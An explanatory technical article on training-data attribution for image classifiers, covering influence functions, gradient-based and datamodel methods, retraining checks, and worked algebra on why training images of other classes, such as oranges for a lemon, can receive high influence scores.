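# Does training-data attribution in image classifiers follow visual similarity or semantic class?

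## What is training-data attribution, and which kinds of similarity are in question?

Training-data attribution is the study of how individual training examples shape the output of a machine-learning model. For a given test example, an attribution method assigns each training example an influence score, a number for how much that training example affects the model's output on the test example. Practitioners use the scores to debug models, select training data and look for biases in a dataset, according to *What is Training Data Attribution?*, a page in Quanda's software documentation.

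Attribution scores for image classifiers are usually shown as a row of pictures, with the test image on the left and the highest-scoring training images beside it. Many rows show expected matches, such as terriers next to a terrier, but others are surprising. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ranks training photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, by their influence on the network Inception-v1. For a test photograph of a lemon, the top images included oranges and apples. An orange has a different label from a lemon, so it is not obvious how it could affect the network's output for one. It looks similar, with a rounded outline, a warm colour and a pitted peel, and it is also close in meaning, since both are citrus fruits. The row of pictures alone cannot show which of these similarities, if any, the score tracks.

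### Loss, gradient and retraining

An image classifier is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, often millions of them. It takes in pixels and returns a probability for each class. The loss measures how badly the classifier does on one labelled image. It is usually minus the logarithm of the probability for the correct class, so a lemon image has a loss of about 0.1 if the classifier gives "lemon" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives 0.1. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, which measures how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Each training step computes the gradient of the loss on some training images and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Training repeats this many times.

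Retraining means going through all of this again from the start with a changed training set, and it supplies the most direct definition of influence. Train once on all $n$ images to get parameters $\hat\theta$. Train again without image $z$ to get $\hat\theta_{-z}$. Then compare the loss $L$ on the test image:

$$\text{effect of } z = L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta).$$

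A positive score means that removing the training image $z$ raises the loss on the test image, so $z$ is called helpful. A negative score means that removing $z$ lowers the loss, so $z$ is called harmful. Papers use different signs and names (some write "proponents" and "opponents"), but every score below follows this convention.

This definition is hard to use directly for two reasons. First, it requires a lot of computation. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so a full answer would take 50,000 further training runs. Second, training starts from random parameters and visits the images in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different classifiers. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore define influence as a change in the whole distribution of models that training could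 produce. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) instead fixes the starting parameters and data order in its retraining checks, so that the output varies only with the data. But Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that removing even one image can change which images fall into which training step, and that small change can lead to quite different parameters. The effect of removing an image can therefore be defined in more than one way, even without any approximation.

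### The influence-function formula

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought to deep learning a shortcut from robust statistics. Instead of deleting $z$, they change its weight in the training loss by a small amount $\varepsilon$ and ask where the best parameters move. At the old optimum the gradient of the average training loss is zero. The extra term adds a push of $\varepsilon \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$, and the parameters shift by $\Delta\theta$ until the curvature of the average loss balances it:

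$$H\,\Delta\theta + \varepsilon\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad \Delta\theta = -\varepsilon\, H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Deleting the image corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$. Multiplying the shift by the test image's gradient turns it into a change in test loss, which is about $1/n$ times the influence score:

$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

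Here $\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$ is the gradient of the loss on the test image at the trained parameters, and the sign $\top$ lays it on its side so that the whole product comes out as a single number. $\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$ is the same gradient for the training image. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which records how sharply that loss curves in each direction of parameter space. Its inverse $H^{-1}$ damps movement in directions where the loss on the training set would climb steeply and enlarges it where the loss is nearly flat. (Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front, because they track what happens when an image gains weight.)

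The middle term, $H^{-1}$, can change the sign of the score. Take a model with two parameters, a test gradient of $(2, 1)$ and a training gradient of $(1, -1)$. The plain product is $2 - 1 = 1$, so the training image looks helpful. If the curvature is 4 along the first parameter and 0.5 along the second, the inverse multiplies the two contributions by 0.25 and 2. The score becomes $0.5 - 2 = -1.5$, and the image is harmful. Koh and Liang found the same effect in a linear classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s. Every training 7 looked helpful to a test 7, and every training 1 harmful, until they included $H^{-1}$, which made many of the 7s harmful.

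On a linear classifier for all ten digits, the formula's predictions closely matched the results of actual retraining for the 500 images with the largest scores. The formula is harder to apply to deep networks because training usually stops short of a minimum, many different parameter settings fit the data equally well, and $H$ may have no inverse. The usual fix, which *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) explains in detail, replaces $H$ with a better-behaved approximation and adds a small constant to its diagonal. The resulting score estimates how the test loss would change if one adjusted the trained network to give $z$ a little more or less weight, while keeping its parameters and its outputs on the training set near their present values. That can differ a good deal from the effect of retraining from scratch without $z$. But Mlodozeniec and colleagues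 prove that, under conditions much weaker than the classical ones, the formula emerges as the limit of differentiating through a long training run. Their result concerns many possible runs, so it leaves open how well the score works for one particular network.

### The main families of methods

For a network with two million parameters, small by current standards, the Hessian has about four trillion entries. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes the influence-function formula practical to compute by treating the layers as independent. Within each layer, it builds the curvature from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, then corrects the scale along each direction. Kreer and colleagues note that fitting the approximation to more data does not eliminate the error from this simplification. Their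 variant, the Bayesian influence function, avoids the Hessian. It makes many small random changes to the trained parameters and scores two images by how closely their losses rise and fall together.

Gradient products drop the curvature term. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which credits a training image with the fall in test loss at each training step that used it. In practice, TracIn takes the dot product of the training and test images' gradients at several saved stages of training, weights each product by the step size and adds them up. Gradient cosine also divides by the lengths of the two gradients, so that a training image with a very large loss does not rank first for every test image. If the training set holds two copies of a photograph, TracIn credits both, whereas leave-one-out retraining gives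 each copy almost no credit because deleting one changes almost nothing.

Training settings strongly affect how well scores computed along the training path match real effects. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested a more elaborate method related to TracIn on small digit classifiers, comparing its scores with the measured effect of dropping an image from a single training step. The rank correlation ranged from about 0.02 at the highest learning rate to 0.72 at the lowest. These scores assumed plain gradient descent, but the networks were trained with AdamW, a now standard optimiser that rescales each step. When the formula followed AdamW's actual steps, the correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.79.

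In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and recorded how confidently each one classified every test image. For each test image, they then fitted a linear formula that predicts this confidence from which training images were included, with one weight per training image. These weights are the influence scores, and they describe what the training procedure tends to produce rather than any single network.

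TRAK (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) is designed to achieve similar accuracy with far fewer models. It treats the trained network as linear in its parameters, compresses each image's gradient with a random projection, and applies a known leave-one-out formula for linear classifiers. It then averages over several networks and sets the smallest scores to zero.

Nearest-neighbour methods rank training images by how close their activations in a network's hidden layer are to those of the test image, without using gradients. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this closeness score exactly equals the effect of an artificial training step that ignores the training image's label. A photograph of an orange would get the same score if it were relabelled "lemon", although training on the two labels would change a real classifier in different ways.

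Some of these families estimate different quantities. Li and colleagues used a linear classifier of clothing images, which was simple enough to compute the effects accurately. They compared the effect of one extra training step on an image with the effect of giving the image slightly more weight and re-optimising fully. The two rankings were nearly uncorrelated. So when TracIn and EK-FAC rank different images highest, both may be accurate estimates of different quantities, or at least one may be wrong, and we cannot tell which by looking at the images.

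### Checking scores against retraining

Park and colleagues regard judging attributions by eye as subjective and unreliable, and they propose the linear datamodeling score (LDS) in its place. The procedure is as follows. Draw random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training set, retrain on each, and record an output $f$ for the test image, such as the log-odds of the correct class. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores $\tau_i$ of the images in it. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation $\rho$ between measured and predicted outputs:

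$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\{f(z_{\text{test}};\hat\theta(S_j))\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\sum_{i \in S_j}\tau_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big).$$

A value of 1 means the scores put the subsets in the correct order, and 0 means they give no information about the order. In their own tests, Park and colleagues drew 100 subsets, each half the size of the training set, and trained five networks on each to average out chance variation. They then averaged the LDS over 2,000 test images.

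Each prediction adds up thousands of scores, so a good LDS is stronger evidence about the whole list than about the few pictures at its top. The LDS can also be unstable. Kreer and colleagues repeated their entire CIFAR-10 experiment with five random seeds, and the LDS varied substantially between seeds, while EK-FAC and their own method stayed close to each other within each seed. They could not tell whether the LDS or influence functions caused the variation.

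### Three kinds of similarity

"The top images look similar" can mean at least three things. One is that they share low-level image statistics, which can be computed from the pixels without a trained network, such as the colour histogram, the directions of edges or the background colour. A photograph of a lemon on a black table and one of a yellow road sign at night have nearly the same colours in nearly the same proportions, but they belong to different semantic classes, and a network that recognises objects would place them far apart.

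Two images have learned feature similarity when they produce similar activations in a trained network. A small white golf ball on a green lawn and an orange that fills the frame against a dark background differ in colour, layout and meaning, but a network that responds strongly to round, dimpled surfaces could give them similar activations. This kind of similarity is the hardest to interpret, because activations can mix appearance with meaning in proportions that nobody chose, and because how similar two images are depends on the network and the layer.

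Semantic similarity is closeness in meaning, which researchers measure by class label or by distance in a hierarchy such as WordNet, where lemon and orange are both classed as citrus fruit. A colour photograph of a whole lemon and a pencil drawing of a sliced one share a label but few pixel statistics, and a network trained only on photographs may represent them very differently.

In ordinary photographs, the three kinds of similarity usually occur together, since lemons tend to be yellow and a network that has learned to name them gives them similar activations. Given a photograph of a lemon, an attribution method could follow any one of the three and return plausible images of lemons. None of the three is the same as influence. In *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023), ready-made network features did well above chance at identifying the training images behind a generated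 picture, but the paper distinguishes visual similarity from influence and trains features specifically for attribution.

### A faithful method and a classifier that relies on appearance

When top-scoring images share a background with the test image, people tend to conflate two questions: whether the score accurately reflects the classifier's behaviour, and whether the classifier itself uses colour or background.

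Suppose that nearly every lemon in a training set lies on green cloth and that few other fruits do. The network may learn to use green cloth as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what defines the class. For a test lemon on green cloth, removing the training lemons on green cloth would then raise the loss more than removing lemons on white plates, even if some of the lemons on white plates match its shape better. A correct attribution method must therefore rank the green-cloth lemons first. It should also mark limes on green cloth as harmful, because they weaken the link between cloth and label. These results would accurately reflect the classifier's reliance on backgrounds, though a reader might think the method was merely matching backgrounds itself.

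The opposite mistake is easier to miss because the results would look more sensible. A nearest-neighbour search with a different network that responds to the shape of fruit would return lemons on every kind of surface, hiding the classifier's dependence on the cloth.

*Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) makes a related distinction between faithfulness, whether an explanation reflects how the model reaches its output, and plausibility, whether it convinces a user. Its minimal test of faithfulness ranks the training images once for the trained network and once for a network with random parameters. If the two rankings agree, the score cannot depend on anything the network has learned. Distance between raw pixels always fails this test because it does not use the network. Even when a method passes, showing that its scores are right still requires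 retraining. Testing whether the classifier uses the green cloth in the test photograph requires no attribution method. One can replace the cloth with a white plate and see whether the probability of "lemon" falls.

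## Why can an image of another class get a high influence score?

In a classifier's last layer, the dot product of two images' gradients equals the similarity of the classifier's errors on them times the similarity of their learned features. An orange with lemon-like features can therefore help or harm the classifier's prediction on a test lemon, depending on which wrong classes the classifier assigns probability to.

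### The gradient of the last layer

Most image classifiers end in the same way. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers $h$, the feature vector. The last layer holds one list of weights $w_c$ for each class $c$ and multiplies it with the features to get a class score $s_c = w_c^\top h$, known as a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

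$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

For an image with label $y$, the loss is $-\log p_y$, which equals $-s_y + \log\sum_k e^{s_k}$. If one logit $s_c$ rises slightly, the logarithm of the sum rises at the rate $p_c$. The term $-s_y$ falls at the rate 1 if $c$ is the correct class and otherwise stays put. The slope of the loss is therefore

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_c} = p_c - \mathbf{1}[c=y] = r_c,$$

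where $\mathbf{1}[c=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. The list of these slopes is the residual $r$, the predicted probabilities minus the true label written as a list of zeros with a single one. Its entry for the correct class is never positive, its other entries are never negative, and together they add up to zero.

A small change in the weights $w_c$ changes the logit $s_c$ in proportion to $h$, so the gradient for those weights is $r_c h$. Take a second image with residual $r'$ and features $h'$. The product of the two gradients, added up over the classes, is

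$$\sum_c (r_c h)^\top (r'_c h') = (r^\top r')\,(h^\top h').$$

Hanawa and colleagues derive this for a linear classifier, where $h$ is the input. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients gives their cosine form, $\cos(r, r')\cos(h, h')$. The same algebra holds for the last layer of a deep network, with learned features in place of pixels, but it covers only that layer's weights.

In many networks the features come out of a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The feature product then cannot be negative, so the residuals alone determine the sign of the score (before any correction for curvature).

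### Why one orange is harmful and another helpful

Suppose a classifier has three classes: lemon, orange and tennis ball. All the numbers in this example are invented. The classifier gives a test lemon the probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, so its residual is $(-0.30, 0.25, 0.05)$. It gives a training orange the probabilities 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05, for a residual of $(0.20, -0.25, 0.05)$. The residual product is

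$$(-0.30)(0.20) + (0.25)(-0.25) + (0.05)(0.05) = -0.12.$$

If the training orange and the test lemon have similar features, their feature product is large and positive, and the score is strongly negative. The orange is more harmful the more it resembles the lemon, because a training step on it raises the orange logit and lowers the lemon logit for every image with similar features, including the test lemon.

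Now suppose the classifier confuses both fruits with tennis balls instead of with each other. The test lemon's residual is $(-0.30, 0.02, 0.28)$ and the orange's is $(0.02, -0.30, 0.28)$. The first two products are each $-0.006$ and the tennis-ball product is about $+0.078$, so the total is about $+0.066$. The orange is now helpful, although its label is unchanged and its features may be too.

Suppose the step size is such that training on the orange changes the test lemon's logits by exactly $-r'$, which is $(-0.02, +0.30, -0.28)$. The lemon logit falls slightly and the orange logit rises, but the tennis-ball logit falls by 0.28. Because tennis ball was the lemon's only serious competitor, the probability of "lemon" rises from 0.70 to about 0.74.

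For any two images with different labels $y$ and $y'$, the residual product is

$$r^\top r' = \sum_{k \neq y,\, y'} p_k\, p'_k \;-\; (1-p_y)\,p'_y \;-\; (1-p'_{y'})\,p_{y'}.$$

The sum covers every class that is wrong for both images, and it is large when the model assigns both images probability for the same wrong class (a shared error). The two subtracted terms are large when the model assigns each image probability for the other's class (a mutual error). An image of another class is helpful when the shared errors outweigh the mutual ones. With three classes, images of two different fruits can share an error on only one class, but with the 1,000 classes of the usual ImageNet task, images of two different classes can share errors on 998.

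This could explain why Kreer and colleagues found oranges near the top for a photograph of a lemon, but checking would require the network's probabilities for each photograph. Even then, the arithmetic would not show whether appearance or meaning is responsible. Lemons and oranges might share errors on "tennis ball" because all three are round and textured, or on another citrus fruit that is close to them in both meaning and looks, and the product would be the same in either case.

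### When the score explains a wrong prediction

A training image of an orange can also top the list for a lemon if the model mistook the lemon for an orange. A score needs a label for the test image, and some methods use the predicted label instead of the true one. Hanawa and colleagues do this because they want to explain the model's prediction.

If the classifier gives a lemon the probabilities 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05, it predicts "orange". With the true label, the residual is $(-0.70, 0.65, 0.05)$, and its product with the residual $(0.20, -0.25, 0.05)$ of the first training orange is $-0.30$. With the predicted label, the residual becomes $(0.30, -0.35, 0.05)$ and the product is $+0.15$. The same orange therefore changes from harmful to helpful when the score uses the label "orange" instead of "lemon". If the images with the highest scores for a lemon are oranges, a reader should first check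 which label the score used.

Mutual errors are easiest to see in the list of harmful images. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, fine-tuned ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on photographs of 20 kinds of objects and ranked the training images by gradient cosine. For a sheep that the network classified as a dog, the most harmful training image was a dalmatian that looked like the sheep. Another harmful image showed both a dog and a sheep, and the dog was the part that mattered most. This pattern follows from the algebra, since the network gave the sheep a high probability of being a dog. Visual similarity to an image of another class can thus produce a large negative score, and a display that sorts by absolute size will mix such images with the helpful ones.

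### How gradient cosine favours the same class

Hanawa and colleagues point out that the residual cosine is never negative for two images of the same class but can be negative for images of different classes. The same algebra gives sharper bounds on the residual cosine, which is at least $\tfrac12$ when the labels match and at most $\tfrac12$ when they differ.

Let $-a$ be the residual's entry for the correct class. The other entries are non-negative and add up to $a$, so their squares add up to at most $a^2$, and the residual's length is at most $\sqrt2\,a$. If a second image has the same label and its correct-class entry is $-a'$, these two entries contribute $aa'$ to the dot product of the residuals, and the other entries cannot reduce it. The cosine between the residuals is therefore at least $aa'/(\sqrt2 a \cdot \sqrt2 a') = \tfrac12$.

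If two images have different labels, only classes that are wrong for both can contribute positively to the dot product of their residuals. Let $u$ and $u'$ be the parts of the two residuals on those classes. The dot product is at most $\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert u'\rVert$. The first residual also has an entry of size $a$ on its image's true class. Since $a$ is at least $\lVert u\rVert$, that residual is at least $\sqrt2$ times as long as $u$, and the same holds for the second residual and $u'$. The cosine between the residuals is therefore at most $\tfrac12$. It equals $\tfrac12$ when the classifier puts all the wrong probability for both images on the same third class.

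So with last-layer gradient cosine and non-negative features, an image of another class can outrank an image of the test image's own class only if its features are closer to the test image's features. The plain gradient product has no such limit. For example, suppose the classifier gives a third training image, another lemon, the probabilities 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01.

| Test lemon's residual | Training image | Its residual | Product | Cosine |
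|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.30, 0.25, 0.05) | Orange, partly taken for a lemon | (0.20, −0.25, 0.05) | −0.120 | −0.94 |
| (−0.30, 0.02, 0.28) | Orange, partly taken for a tennis ball | (0.02, −0.30, 0.28) | +0.066 | 0.39 |
| (−0.30, 0.02, 0.28) | Lemon, classified almost perfectly | (−0.05, 0.04, 0.01) | +0.019 | 0.70 |

With equal features, the plain product gives the orange that shares the tennis-ball error a score more than three times that of the well-classified lemon. The lemon has little loss left to reduce, so its gradient is small. Gradient cosine ignores the size of the gradient and ranks the lemon first. Two methods can therefore rank images of different classes first even when they use the same network and gradients. Large gradients are a common reason why some methods favour other classes.

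Hanawa and colleagues also tested a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. For each test image, they sampled one training image of the same class and one of a different class, then compared the gradient cosines with the residual cosines. They concluded that the residual term is essential in deep networks too.

In another test, they merged the original classes at random into two groups, trained networks to predict the group, and checked whether the top-ranked training image belonged to the test image's original class. The residual cosine alone did about as well as chance. It could hardly have done better, because with only two outputs every residual is a multiple of $(-1, 1)$, so the residual cosine is exactly 1 for every training image in the test image's group. Only the rest of the gradient can distinguish a frog from a cat in the same group.

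### The sign rule for two classes

With only two classes, images with different labels cannot share an error on a third class. Their residuals are $(-a, a)$ and $(a', -a')$, and the product of these is $-2aa'$, which is negative unless one of the images has no loss. The last-layer gradient product for an image of the other class therefore has the opposite sign to the feature product.

This explains the pattern that Koh and Liang found with handwritten 1s and 7s. Their classifier was linear in the pixels, and pixel values are never negative, so without the inverse Hessian every training 1 had to be harmful to a test 7. Their full formula for two classes, in the sign convention used above, is

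$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = y\,y_{\text{test}} \cdot \sigma(-y_{\text{test}}\theta^\top x_{\text{test}}) \cdot \sigma(-y\,\theta^\top x) \cdot x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} x.$$

The labels $y$ and $y_{\text{test}}$ are $+1$ or $-1$. Each factor with the logistic function $\sigma$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong class for one of the two images, so both factors are positive. When the images belong to different classes, the product of the labels is $-1$, so a training image from the other class can be helpful only if $x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} x$ is negative.

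A small example shows how two lists of non-negative features can have a negative product once curvature enters. Let the test image have features $(1, 0.2)$ and the training image $(0.2, 1)$. Their plain product is 0.4. Suppose that the two features usually rise and fall together across the training set, so that the curvature matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 off it. Then

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\ 1\end{pmatrix} = -1.2.$$

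The inverse shrinks what nearly all training images have in common and enlarges the contrast between the two features. The training and test images have opposite signs on that contrast, since one is strong where the other is weak. If they also belong to different classes, that adds a second minus sign, which cancels the first and makes the training image helpful. It helps because it differs from the test image on the features the classifier uses.

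Conversely, some training 7s are harmful to a test 7. Their pixels overlap with the test image's, but the curvature-corrected product is negative, so training on them makes the label "7" less likely for the test image.

The rule extends beyond the last layer. With two classes, the loss depends on the network's parameters only through the difference between the two logits, $m = s_2 - s_1$. For two images with different labels, the gradient product over the whole network is $-aa'\,\nabla m^\top \nabla m'$. The inverse Hessian goes between the two gradients. An image of the other class is helpful only if the training step that raises its $m$ would lower the test image's $m$. In a deep network this can happen even without the Hessian, because gradients in earlier layers take both signs.

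Shared errors on a third class may explain why an ImageNet picture gets a high influence score for a picture of another class, but they cannot explain it in an experiment with only two classes. For example, Koh and Liang used only dogs and fish, and found that a training picture of a dog helped the model classify a test picture of a fish.

With three or more classes, the inverse Hessian usually prevents a clean split into residuals and features. The last layer's Hessian averages, over the training images, a matrix built from each image's probabilities combined with one built from its features. Since the probabilities vary from image to image, the average does not separate into two parts. If one approximates it by two separate matrices, $A$ for the logits and $B$ for the features, the split returns as

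$$(r^\top A^{-1} r')\,(h^\top B^{-1} h').$$

EK-FAC starts from two such matrices but then corrects the scale of each direction, so the score again doesn't split exactly into two factors. Even without that correction, either factor can change sign. The lemon-and-orange arithmetic is therefore exact for plain gradient products but only a guide for influence functions.

### What earlier layers add

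The product of two gradients is a sum over parameters, so one can group it by layer without any approximation:

$$g^\top g' = \sum_{\ell} g_\ell^\top g'_\ell.$$

Dandi and Jacot (2021), in *Understanding Layer-wise Contributions in Deep Neural Networks through Spectral Analysis*, use the same sum for gradients of a network's output. The step to gradients of the loss is short. Take a layer that multiplies its input activations $a_\ell$ by a weight matrix. Let $\delta_\ell$ be the slope of the loss with respect to the result of that multiplication, which training computes by working backwards from the loss. The layer's gradient is $\delta_\ell a_\ell^\top$, and its contribution to the sum is

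$$g_\ell^\top g'_\ell = (\delta_\ell^\top \delta'_\ell)\,(a_\ell^\top a'_\ell).$$

In the last layer, $\delta_\ell$ is the residual and $a_\ell$ is the feature vector, which gives the earlier result. In the layers before it, $\delta_\ell$ is the residual passed back through the later layers, which combine its entries differently for each image. So two images with a negative residual product in the last layer can have a positive signal product in an earlier one. The labels still affect this product, but comparing shared and mutual errors no longer determines its sign.

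A convolution applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in an image. Its gradient therefore adds up contributions from all positions, and the product of two such gradients contains every pair of positions. *Tensor Programs II* (2020) writes out this double sum for the gradients of a network's output. For the loss, and for patches the size of the filter, it becomes

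$$g_\ell^\top g'_\ell = \sum_{s,t} (\delta_s^\top \delta'_t)\,(q_s^\top q'_t),$$

where $q_s$ is the patch of the first image around position $s$ and $q'_t$ is the patch of the second image around position $t$.

In the first convolution, these patches are pixels, so low-level image statistics enter the score directly. For example, in a patch of three by three pixels with three colour channels, scaled so that mid-grey is 0, plain yellow might be $+1$ in red and green and $-1$ in blue. The product of this patch with another yellow patch is 27, and with a plain blue patch of the opposite values it is $-27$. A grey patch that goes from dark on the left to bright on the right, with columns of $-1$, 0 and $+1$, has a product of 18 with a copy of itself and 0 with a copy turned on its side. The score therefore depends on both colour and edge direction. It depends less on position, because yellow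 at the top left of one image can match yellow at the bottom right of the other.

But matching pixels are not enough for a high score, because each patch product is multiplied by a signal product. If changing the filter's output on a patch of yellow tablecloth would barely affect the loss, $\delta_s$ is close to zero there, and the tablecloth adds almost nothing to the score however well it matches. Matching patches can also cancel out when their signal products have different signs. Colour and edges can therefore affect the score through the first convolution, but how much depends on the trained network.

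The random-parameter test of Hanawa and colleagues provides indirect evidence that fixed pixel overlap does not determine the ranking. The patch products in the first layer are the same in the trained and the random network, unless the images enter the two networks differently. But for gradient cosine, the rank correlations between the two were between $-0.07$ and $0.01$ in their convolutional networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The residuals also differ between a trained and a random network, and that alone could change the ranking. The result rules out a ranking by pixels alone, but pixels could still contribute substantially.

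### How much does each layer contribute?

A layer's parameter count does not show how much the layer contributes to an influence score. In ResNet-18, the first convolution holds 9,408 of about 11.7 million parameters, less than 0.1%. But for a 224×224 image, each of those weights is applied at 12,544 positions, and its gradient sums the contributions from all of them.

For gradient cosine, one can write each layer's weight explicitly:

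$$\cos(g, g') = \sum_\ell \frac{\lVert g_\ell\rVert\,\lVert g'_\ell\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g'\rVert}\,\cos(g_\ell, g'_\ell).$$

A layer matters more when its gradients are large, but its share of the total score can mislead because a ranking depends only on differences between training images. Suppose the first convolution contributes 5 to an orange's score and 5 to a lemon's, while the last layer contributes 1 to the orange's and 3 to the lemon's. The first convolution supplies 10 of the 14 points, but the lemon ranks higher only because of the last layer. A better measure is the covariance between a layer's contribution and the total score across training images, divided by the variance of the total score. These shares add up to 1, and a layer that contributes equally to every image's score has a share of zero.

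Theory gives a reason to expect different layers to learn different things. Dandi and Jacot prove that the first layer of a wide two-layer network contributes relatively more to learning functions that change quickly as the input changes. In their expansion, the first layer's coefficient for a component of degree $i$ is $i^2$ times the second layer's, so the two are equal at degree 1 and the first layer's is nine times as large at degree 3. They give the example that early layers in image networks often detect edges, while later ones detect the presence of a class. The two-layer result is for idealised networks with random weights, so it does not quantify the role of colour or edges in a trained classifier.

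Many practitioners save memory by computing gradients for only some layers, but the result for one layer can differ greatly from the result for the whole network. In *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape*, Schioppa (2024) fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 and computed gradient products for 4,096 pairs of texts. The correlation between a single layer's product and the full product was 0.16 for the token embeddings, which turn words into numbers, about 0.9 for layers 2 to 4, and 0.38 for layer 6. In BART, another language model, it ranged from 0.41 to 0.91. A random projection that compressed the whole network's gradient to 8,192 numbers reached a correlation of 0.98, and Schioppa advises against selecting layers at all.

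These figures measure how well each layer's score agrees with the full score, not how much the layer contributes to it. A layer that contributes little can still correlate strongly with the total if its score rises and falls with those of layers that contribute a lot. The figures are also for plain gradient products without a Hessian, and they don't include a comparison to retraining.

Other results are more favourable to using only some layers. *Concept Influence* (2026) found that most scores from a subset of layers closely matched the scores from all layers. This is compatible with Schioppa's result, since several layers together can preserve more of the sum than one layer can. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) disputes earlier advice to use the first layers of language models and tries other ways to combine scores from different layers. It evaluates scores by how well they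 identify training examples that damage the model, and the best layer for that may not be the one closest to the full score.

Retraining only a network's last layer can give poor estimates of a training image's influence. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained 4,000 networks on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They estimated a training image's influence on a test image by comparing how often networks trained with and without the training image classified the test image correctly. They then tried a version that needed less compute, in which they trained one network on all the data, froze its features, and retrained only the last layer on each subset. This version gave much worse influence estimates and failed completely to detect memorised images, which a network classifies correctly only if it has trained on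 them.

The residual-times-feature formula explains how an image of another class can get a high score, but it covers only the last layer and so may miss much of that image's effect on training. A likely reason is that the network that produced the frozen features had already trained on every image, so leaving an image out of the last layer's training could not undo its effect on the features. Feldman and Zhang conclude that most memorisation happens in the deeper representation, not in the last layer.

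Bacha and George mapped which parts of a training image mattered for the gradient cosine at individual layers of ResNet-18. In their example with a training photograph containing a dog, the highlighted object stayed the same through most of the network, and the highlighted area spread out in the last convolutional block. The maps show which regions matter at each layer, but they do not measure how much that layer adds to the score.

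*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that could supply the missing figures. It follows a training run and divides the change in the network's output among training images, training steps and individual parameters, with a separate term for weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. The pieces add up to the final output, so summing over one layer's parameters gives that layer's contribution for each training image. For two small image classifiers, the reconstructed outputs matched all of the trained networks' decisions.

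However, their case studies of layers use transformers, one trained on modular arithmetic and the other on text. In both, the relative importance of the layers changed during training. In the text model, EuroLLM, most of the early improvement came through the feed-forward layers, and the attention layers became relatively more important after about 60,000 steps. If image classifiers behave similarly, the relative importance of the first convolution will depend on when one measures it, and a score computed from the final network could differ from one summed over the whole training run.

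An exact division of the training run also doesn't predict what would happen without a particular image. When Eichin and colleagues tested this on their image classifiers, its scores did about as well as TracIn's and slightly worse than TRAK's, and none of the methods did well.

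## What do influential images from other classes look like?

Most published examples resemble the test image in shape, colour or background, and they can be helpful or harmful. But in an early experiment on dogs and fish, some of the most helpful images for a fish were dogs that the network represented very differently from the fish.

### Dogs that help a network recognise a fish

Koh and Liang took photographs of dogs and fish from ImageNet, with 900 training images per class, and trained two classifiers on them. One was a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, which compares two images only by the distance between their pixels:

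$$k(x, x') = e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x'\rVert^2}.$$

The kernel is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as the distance between images grows. The other classifier was Inception v3, already trained on ImageNet, with every layer frozen except the last. The influence of the training images was then computed on one photograph of a fish that both classifiers got right.

In the support vector machine, influence fell with pixel distance, and distant images had almost none. Nearby fish were mostly helpful and dogs mostly harmful, so the classifier worked much like a nearest-neighbour search. A faithful attribution method should give this result, because the kernel uses only pixel distance.

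Influence was much less correlated with pixel distance in Inception than in the support vector machine. Inception's two most helpful images shared a clownfish's distinctive markings, while the support vector machine's top two matched the test image only superficially. In Inception, both fish and dogs could help or harm, and some of the most helpful images were dogs. By the sign rule for two classes, a dog could help only if its curvature-corrected feature product with the test fish was negative. This fits Koh and Liang's observation that the network represented these dogs very differently from the fish.

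Training all of Inception instead of freezing its earlier layers might have produced fewer helpful images that look nothing like the fish. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer on CIFAR-100, they found 457 high-influence pairs of training and test images, most with no visual similarity. When they retrained the whole network, most high-influence pairs looked alike. The comparison is loose because CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and the dog and fish task has two.

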